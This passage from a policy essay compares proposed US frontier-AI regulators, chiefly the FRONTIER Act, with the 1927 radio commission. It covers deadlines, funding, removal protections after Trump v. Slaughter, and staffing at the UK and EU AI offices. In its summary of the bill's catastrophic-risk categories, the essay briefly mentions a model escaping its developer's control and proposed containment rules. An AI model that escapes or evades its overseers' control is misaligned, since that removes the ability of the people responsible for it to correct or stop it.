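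Later that month, Republicans on the House Science Committee produced a separate draft, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would also establish an AI centre in law, by amending the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

### The FRONTIER Act's missing office

Obernolte and Trahan's next bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would create a regulator with far more power. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted the committee to take it up in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he also wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language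 to FRONTIER Act*. The bill will die if the present Congress does not pass it before ending on 3 January 2027.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The bill is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

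- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the private organisations that assess developers. The bill creates this post in its twenty-first definition, under which the Secretary of Commerce shall appoint the Under Secretary. It sets no term, qualifications or grounds for dismissal, and has no section establishing an office.

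The bill does not require a Senate vote on the appointment either, although the department's other under secretaries need one. A LessWrong essay, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, suggests that this omission is left over from the June draft, which gave similar duties to a CAISI director appointed by the Secretary. The July bill does not mention CAISI, so it does not transfer the centre's staff, files or testing agreements to the Under Secretary, whereas the 1934 Act provided for such a transfer.

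### Three sets of rules in 180 days

The Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of regulations within 180 days:

- minimum requirements for each large developer's safety framework, its written plan for managing catastrophic risks;
- rules for licensing and supervising the private assessors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations;
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to trigger further duties.

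By the same date, the Under Secretary would also need a confidential system for reporting safety incidents and another for developers' own risk assessments. Unlike the radio commission's one year, the 180 days would start when the bill became law, even if nobody had been appointed. The Under Secretary would have to publish each set of rules in draft and invite comments. Agencies often allow 60 days for comments, which would leave 120 days to hire staff, write the drafts, answer the comments and issue the final rules.

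A missed deadline would delay some duties but not others. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks and register after a year whether or not the rules were ready. But the largest developers would not have to hire an assessor until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for new clients. If the office could not process applications, outside assessment would start later, and the bill sets no date by which it must begin.

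The assessors would do most of the technical work. An assessor would report on its client developer at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems. The assessor would then have seven days to judge whether the proposed fixes were enough. The Under Secretary would receive the results and could demand a further assessment at any time.

Under the bill's minimum schedule, each of the largest developers would generate about ten routine filings a year: four summaries of risks from its internal use of models, two assessments, two responses, an audit and a registration. Five such companies would generate about 50, while the radio commission had thousands of applications a year. The AI office's work would still be hard, because each filing could concern a system that few people outside the company understood.

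The bill's test for that work is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is more specific than the radio commission's public interest standard, but officials would still have to weigh benefits and risks that have no common unit. Before licensing an assessor, the Under Secretary would have to find that every part of its plan was adequate to meet the test. Like the radio commission, the office would draw on outside expertise, setting up panels of experts to advise it on these licences.

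The office would also be the main check on the assessors, because the bill shields them from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed, except when wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

### Fees for registration only

The bill's only funding is a registration fee for large developers, which must cover the cost of running the registration system. The fee doesn't cover rule-making, licensing assessors or reading incident reports. Developers would not have to register until a year after the bill became law, about six months after the three sets of rules were due. Agencies normally hand such fees to the Treasury unless a law lets them keep the money, and the bill does not.

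Everything else would depend on appropriations that the bill does not authorise. Congress could still fund the office, because an agency can receive money without a separate authorisation. But the bill drops the $100 million a year that was in the June draft, while giving the government much more to do. It also has no provisions on staff numbers, pay, faster hiring or borrowing staff from other agencies.

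State attorneys general who chose to receive the reports could help enforce the bill by suing developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill would stop states from imposing new disclosure, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

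The bill has no sunset date, and its limit on state laws no longer ends after three years. As written, the limit would apparently apply as soon as the bill became law, but most federal duties would start later, some by a year or more.

### Emergency orders

The bill would give its strongest power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice.

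The timetable would be demanding for a small office. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, lasting at most 45 days. If the developer asked for a hearing on day 10, the last day allowed, the Secretary could take until day 40 to hold it and decide. That would leave five days to issue a final order, with written findings, before the provisional order expired. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need new findings.

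At the hearing, the Secretary would have to produce the evidence and show that it was adequate. The bill makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the department lacked the experts to defend an order, no other agency could step in on the same grounds.

### The November proposals

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision would create an Office of AI Security under an assistant secretary subject to Senate confirmation. This answers two of the objections to the July bill, that it created no office and required no Senate vote on a leader. An assistant secretary ranks below an under secretary, and confirmation can take months, as it did for several radio commissioners.

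The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their own plan, the SAFE AI Act, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Congress cannot vote on the outline until someone turns it into a bill.

### The Slaughter case and a future commission

Neither the June draft nor either version of the FRONTIER Act would create a multi-member commission. Congress has often used commissions to give regulators some independence from the president, usually by allowing the president to dismiss members only for specific reasons, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld that restriction for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

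*Trump v. Slaughter*, a 2026 Supreme Court case, began in March 2025, when Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without claiming that she had done anything wrong. In September 2025 the Court let the dismissal stand while it considered whether Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss commissioners. An AI commission that wrote rules and punished violations would do the same kind of work as the Federal Trade Commission, so anyone designing one has to plan for members whom the president can dismiss at will.

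If the president can remove members at will, a fixed term only sets the longest time a member can serve. Limits on how many members may come from one party also weaken, because they do not require the president to appoint anyone from the other party. Trump dismissed Slaughter and the Federal Trade Commission's other Democrat, leaving only Republicans.

A commission would still have some advantages over a single official. The Senate could vote on each member, and the members would have to agree on decisions and could publish dissents, as Ira Robinson did in 1928. The radio commission's successor has operated since 1934 without an explicit rule against dismissing its members. The case matters less for the pending bills, because the officials they create would answer to the president through the Secretary of Commerce anyway.

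The table compares the radio commission at its start with CAISSI and the main proposals.

| | Legal basis | Duration | Leadership | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio commission, March 1927 | Radio Act of 1927 | Licensing powers for one year from the first meeting | Five commissioners appointed by the president, subject to Senate confirmation | No appropriation; a few clerks and borrowed experts |
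| CAISSI, late 2026 | Commerce Department decision, no statute | No end date and no guarantee | Acting director who also heads NIST; informal reporting to the White House | $10 million a year; very small staff |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Would establish the centre by law | Funding authorised for three years; some state laws barred for three years | Director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce | $100 million a year authorised |
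| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Would create an Under Secretary in a definition | No end date | Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce | Fees for registration only; no staffing provisions |
| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 revision | Would create an Office of AI Security | Full text to follow | Assistant secretary confirmed by the Senate | Full text to follow |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Outline only | Awaiting a bill | Awaiting a bill | Awaiting a bill |

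## Choices in staffing and mandating a frontier AI agency

People disagree about whether Congress should create a new AI agency. In *Why we need a Federal Artificial Intelligence Commission*, the retired engineer Bob Topper proposes one modeled on the radio commission. He wants the new commission to act as trustee of the public knowledge that companies use to train their models, much as the government became trustee of the airwaves, and to require models to reach truthful conclusions.

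Topper is right that a regulator can enforce a licence, while nobody can enforce a company's promise to behave well. But radio licensing was justified by a shortage of channels, since two stations in one town could not share one. AI training has no such shortage, because any number of companies can train models on the same book. The Radio Act also barred the Federal Radio Commission from censoring programmes, whereas Topper's commission would have to decide which statements were true.

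Reed Hundt (2026), who chaired the FCC from 1993 to 1997, makes a more practical case in *An Artificial Intelligence-Focused Telecom Act* for one expert agency that works closely with AI companies. His reason is that about a dozen federal agencies and more than a dozen congressional committees now share responsibility for AI. He thinks the companies would benefit too, since they are investing tens of billions of dollars and cannot plan around improvised government decisions.

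The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023) argues against a new regulator. Existing agencies already understand cars, medicines and consumer fraud, and an agency covering every use of AI would end up regulating the whole economy. A single-industry agency is also easy to capture, because established firms help write the first rules and can use them to raise their rivals' costs.

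R Street's point about expertise is strong against a commission as broad as Topper's but weaker against an office that deals only with catastrophic risks from frontier models, since R Street accepts that AI has a common core of technical knowledge. The warning about capture applies to both. The radio commission fitted its 1928 plan around the stations already on the air.

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026) proposes that Congress first study the question through a commission of legislators, former officials, AI developers and independent experts, with six months to produce an initial report. She wrote in late October 2026, so even a commission that started at once would have reported in late April 2027. She also wants some steps taken immediately, including government safety reviews.

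A temporary body suits this job better than it suited radio licensing, because an advisory commission can close without leaving anyone unregulated. Six months may be optimistic, though. One of Baird's precedents, a private task force, produced a blueprint for intelligence reform in six months after the attacks of September 2001, but the official 9/11 Commission took up the task force's recommendations over the following 20 months.

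### Where the radio comparison is weak

Radio listeners could hear interference, and many wrote to Washington about it. The public has no similar warning when an AI model could help someone build a weapon. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that AI's effects are harder to observe directly (*Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*). The radio commission managed for five years without its own inspectors, but an AI agency would need from the start people who can test models.

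AI also changes faster than radio did. The physics of interference stayed the same throughout the radio commission's life, and most of the 1928 channel plan outlasted the commission. R Street noted in 2023 that companies were updating AI systems weekly or daily, so an audit could be out of date before auditors finished it.

An AI agency would have an easier job than the radio commission in one respect, because it could approve every model that met its standard without taking anything from another developer. It would therefore have little need for the contested hearings that took up so much of the commission's time.

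The gap between government and industry pay is much wider than it probably was in radio. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, pays up to £145,000 (about $196,000 at the exchange rate Transformer used), according to its *Expression of Interest*. Transformer reports that technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures, at least five times as much.

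### A sunset date or a permanent agency

Congress extended the radio commission's mandate three times without using the extensions to fix the Radio Act's best-known faults, and it used one extension to add the regional quotas. That record favours making an AI agency permanent. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also supports permanence, recommending that Congress authorise the government's existing AI testing centre partly to protect its mission from political turnover.

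The case for a sunset date is that nobody knows what AI regulation should look like in five years, and a permanent law can preserve a mistake. For example, the July version of the FRONTIER Act let officials raise the amount of computing that brings a model under the law, but not lower it. If smaller models became dangerous, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them, and a sunset date would at least prompt it to revisit the law.

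But a sunset date is dangerous if Congress fails to act before it. From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security regulated security at high-risk chemical plants under temporary authority. Congress renewed that authority repeatedly, then let it lapse in July 2023, and the inspections stopped. The 1927 Act was safer in this respect because it named the Secretary of Commerce to take over from the commission.

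The mandate's end date also has to fall late enough for Congress to have results to judge. Under the FRONTIER Act's timetable, the rules for outside assessors would be due after six months. If officials then took three months to license the first assessor, the largest developers would have another year to hire one, and the first regular report could arrive six months after that, for a total of 27 months. A one-year mandate like the radio commission's would end before anyone had assessed a model under the law, and even a four-year mandate would leave less than two years of results.

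A sunset date is less certain to deter recruits. AISI has grown quickly although Parliament has passed no law to establish it. The EU's AI Office has a permanent statute to enforce, yet the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises one-year contracts, extendable to six years in total. Specialists probably care more about the length of their contracts than about the agency's legal lifespan.

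A reasonable compromise is a permanent agency whose technical rules expire. If a computing threshold lapsed after three years, for example, officials would have to defend it again or replace it, while the staff kept their jobs and developers still had a regulator. The staff would redo some work unnecessarily, but Congress would not have to keep renewing the agency itself.

### One head or a commission

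The radio commission's seats were often empty, once for more than eight months, but the remaining members could still act. They could also disagree in public, as Ira Robinson did over the 1928 plan. A commission has these advantages over a single official whose departure leaves nobody in charge.

The Supreme Court has since removed another reason for having a commission. On 29 June 2026 it ruled six to three that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had allowed Congress to protect them from such dismissal. The ruling covers only that commission, but its reasoning probably applies to any agency that issues binding rules, judges cases or sues companies for the government.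 On the same day, the Court let members of the Federal Reserve's board keep their protection because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would lack.

Rebecca Slaughter, the dismissed commissioner, had argued that independence lets agencies decide on the merits. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) contrasts her view with that of James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations. Burnham doesn't think an independent agency can exist, because everything in the government has to belong to one of its three branches. The ABA Journal reported that Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that the decision would upset the structure of expert bodies such as the FCC.

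Hundt thinks the greater loss is bipartisanship. When he chaired the FCC, members from the other party could make trouble for him over new rules, so he worked to get nearly every decision passed unanimously. Unanimous votes made the rules harder to overturn in court and easier for companies to accept. A president who can dismiss the other party's members can avoid that bargaining.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members, or a supermajority, before a commission could act. On a five-member commission split three to two, a rule requiring four votes would force the majority to win over at least one opponent.

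Such a rule can easily stop an agency. A four-vote rule would have blocked every decision by the radio commission for 68 days in early 1929, when the commission had only three members. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022, and almost 3,800 cases piled up.

Agencies with a single head have vacancies too, as CAISI has shown, but a vacancy does less damage when there are capable people underneath. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had an interim director in 2026, but by its own account it also had a chief technology officer who had led a team at OpenAI and a chief scientist with experience at the top AI companies. In July its parent department reported that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models (DSIT, 2026). The EU AI Office instead had vacancies below the top. In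 autumn 2025 it still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December.

A single head is probably the better choice now for an office that might have to issue an emergency order within days. The Senate should confirm the head, and the law should name a deputy who takes over automatically. The case for a commission is stronger where decisions can wait and will last for years, as with the allocation of radio channels.

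### Money in the founding law or money voted later

The radio commission began without its own appropriation, probably because of a filibuster, and relied on an allotment from the department it was supposed to be independent of. Congress could avoid this problem for an AI agency by including the first year's funding in the law that creates it.

Lawmakers have good reasons to resist putting money in an agency's founding law. Annual appropriations are one of their main ways of controlling an agency, and they matter more now that Congress cannot protect commissioners from the president. Spending bills also go through different committees, so including money can slow the founding law down or give opponents another reason to object. These arguments are much stronger against permanent funding than against one year of start-up money, which would leave Congress free to cut the agency's budget the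 following year.

Britain has shown that an AI body can have steady funding without a statute. AISI began with £100 million. The science department's spending plans, DSIT (2025), gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, equal to half the £240 million planned for those last four years. The department can still reallocate the money, and £60 million a year buys less as prices rise. But managers who know roughly what the budget will be in three years can offer three-year jobs.

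According to the notice for the EU AI Office's 2027 posts, the European Commission may postpone or cancel recruitment, depending on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. Anyone thinking of leaving a secure job for one of these posts faces much the same uncertainty as an engineer considering a job at the Federal Radio Commission in 1928.

At AISI's spending per person, CAISI's budget of $10 million a year would pay for roughly 28 people. In August 2025 AISI had about 250 people and a budget of £66 million, which is £264,000 (about $356,000) per person, including computing and other costs.

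### An agency's own experts or borrowed ones

The Federal Radio Commission borrowed better engineers than it could have hired, but several of them had a stake in its decisions, and it had nobody on its own staff to check their advice. The lesson for a frontier AI agency is to hire permanent experts early.

An AI agency may be unable to get the expertise it needs without borrowing staff from outside government. The think tank CNAS (2025) found that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies while the government was trying to catch up. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), which looked at national security emergencies, likewise found that most of the critical expertise was outside government. An agency that refused to borrow might end up with staff who could not follow what the companies told them.

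The two largest foreign bodies have hired differently. The EU's 2026 figures come from Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Testing and research, by agreement with developers | Enforcing the AI Act, with power to demand information and impose fines |
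| Staff in 2025 | About 250, of whom about 90 technical | More than 125 |
| Staff in 2026 | More than 100 technical | More than 140, with over 40 in the safety unit; 71 in the two enforcement units |
| Budget reported in 2025 | £66 million (about $89 million) | €46.5 million (about $55 million) |
| Advertised pay | £65,000 to £145,000 | $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax |
| Who can apply | Almost any nationality for many technical jobs | EU citizens |

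AISI pays above the usual civil service scale by adding a technical allowance to the basic salary. At the top level, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the basic salary of £74,605. The EU has rigid pay scales, and its hiring takes several months, during which some candidates accept other jobs. At least two AI Office staff moved to AISI in 2025.

The AI Office has grown slowly. About half a year before its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 staff, about 30 of them working on the AI Act, and asked for more than 200. In autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to at least 160. In 2026 the Commission put the number at "more than 140".

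The comparison doesn't prove that pay made the difference, because AISI also recruits from a wider pool and was set up to avoid much of the usual bureaucracy, and research may appeal to scientists more than enforcement does. AISI has attracted senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind even though its top salary is a fraction of what the companies pay. Some specialists will evidently accept a large pay cut for interesting work and early access to new models.

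American agencies can borrow staff from universities and some non-profit organisations under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, or appoint outside experts as consultants. The Institute for Law & AI found that slow hiring, security clearances and conflict-of-interest rules slow these routes. The America First Policy Institute wants a part-time reserve of technologists and a special hiring authority for AI experts. It says the government can't compete partly because its rules make recruits sell their investments.

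Relaxing those rules would bring in more people, but a researcher on loan from an AI company, or one who still owned its shares, could gain from lenient regulation, as could the radio engineers whose employers or clients wanted good channels. A proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists would avoid some of these conflicts of interest by having federally funded research centres, which work for the government under long-term contracts, assess how companies evaluate their models. These centres could keep specialists for longer than a one-year loan, though they would have to compete with the same private salaries.

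An agency that borrows expertise still needs enough permanent staff to question the advice it gets, and the federal government has been losing such people. Mary Ellen Callahan argues in Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) that any collective effort on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise, starting now. Nuclear security illustrates what can happen without enough staff. Sean Michael Newhouse reported in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (2026) that Congress's auditors found the National Nuclear Security Administration had lost more staff than it had recently gained, and that oversight of the security of nuclear material had shrunk.

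### One duty or several

The regional quotas took up time that the radio commission's engineers and lawyers could barely spare, and blocked some sensible uses of the band. This is a reason to give a small new agency one job, such as reducing catastrophic risk from frontier models.

But the quotas addressed a real complaint, that the commission was neglecting the South. An AI agency that focused only on catastrophes might likewise ignore who loses and who benefits from AI. Legislators are also more likely to defend an agency's budget if their voters benefit from its work.

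Hundt's plan includes a distributional task of this kind. He wants the national government to hold an auction that matches data centre developers with willing towns. Developers would offer benefits such as cheap, clean power, and towns that did not want a data centre would not bid. The auction may be a good idea, but another body could run it, because it requires experts in electricity, land use and auctions, and an agency needs different experts to test models.

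The EU's AI Office has a milder version of the quota problem. Nobody has found a formal rule that it must balance its staff among the 27 member states, but Transformer reports that political pressure to do so has slowed recruitment and shrunk the pool of candidates. The office also has well over 100 responsibilities, nearly one for every employee it had in autumn 2025.

In 2025 the EU considered giving its AI Office more work. A proposal described by the Council of the EU would put the office in charge of many AI systems built on general-purpose models or embedded in very large online platforms. According to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, the office planned to hire 53 people for this work and for running a scheme in which companies try out AI systems under supervision. Congress planned less well in 1928, when it added the quotas and left a commission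 of about 30 people to carry them out. If lawmakers want an AI agency to do a second job, they should at least approve the staff for it at the same time.

### What a 180-day deadline would require

The FRONTIER Act would give its new office 180 days from enactment to write its main rules. If the 1927 Act, enacted on 23 February, had set the same deadline, the radio commission's main rules would have been due on 22 August 1927. The commission first met 20 days into that period. It set up its legal division ten months after the deadline and its engineering division eleven months after it.

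The commission might have met an August 1927 deadline for writing general rules, since it had reassigned nearly every station by the middle of June. But writing rules was a different task, and the commission was slow at it, so it would probably have adopted whatever its private advisers proposed.

An AI office would have even less time to write its draft rules. To allow 60 days for public comments and another 45 to answer them and finish the rules by day 180, it would have to publish the drafts on day 75. If recruitment began on day one and took three months, a new hire would arrive on day 90, two weeks after the drafts were published. The office would therefore need its drafters on staff almost from the start.

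The table roughly estimates how many people that would take. It uses the kinds of jobs the European Commission has advertised for its AI Office, such as technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, and adds economists to estimate what the rules would cost.

| Work due within 180 days | Technical staff | Lawyers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements for developers' safety frameworks | 4 | 2 | – |
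| Licensing rules for outside assessors | 2 | 3 | 2 audit specialists |
| Criteria for changes to models and frameworks | 3 | 1 | – |
| Two confidential reporting systems | 3 | 1 | – |
| Shared work | – | – | 1 head, 2 economists, 3 operations specialists, 3 paralegals |
| **Total: 30** | **12** | **7** | **11** |

Twelve technical people could just about cover the eight fields that the Institute for Law & AI lists, which range from testing models and defending them against attack to hardware and data forensics. Some of those fields matter more in an emergency than in writing rules, so the office could add them later. The number of people needed could easily be 20 or 50, though.

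Thirty people would cost about $3.7 million for the 180 days, using the earlier guess of $250,000 a person per year for CAISSI. If Congress had appropriated money for the office, funding would therefore be a smaller obstacle than time. The quickest source of staff would be CAISSI, if the law transferred its people and records as the 1934 Act did for the radio commission. But CAISSI is so small that the office would still need to borrow lawyers and economists from other agencies.

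Congress could also count the American office's deadline from a later date. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not require developers to hand over information or give access to their models until August 2026. The delay gave the AI Office an extra year to recruit, though it still grew more slowly than planned. If the American deadline ran only from the appointment of the office's head, a president who disliked the law could delay it by appointing nobody. A safer rule would set the deadline at 180 days after the head's first day or one year after enactment, whichever came first.
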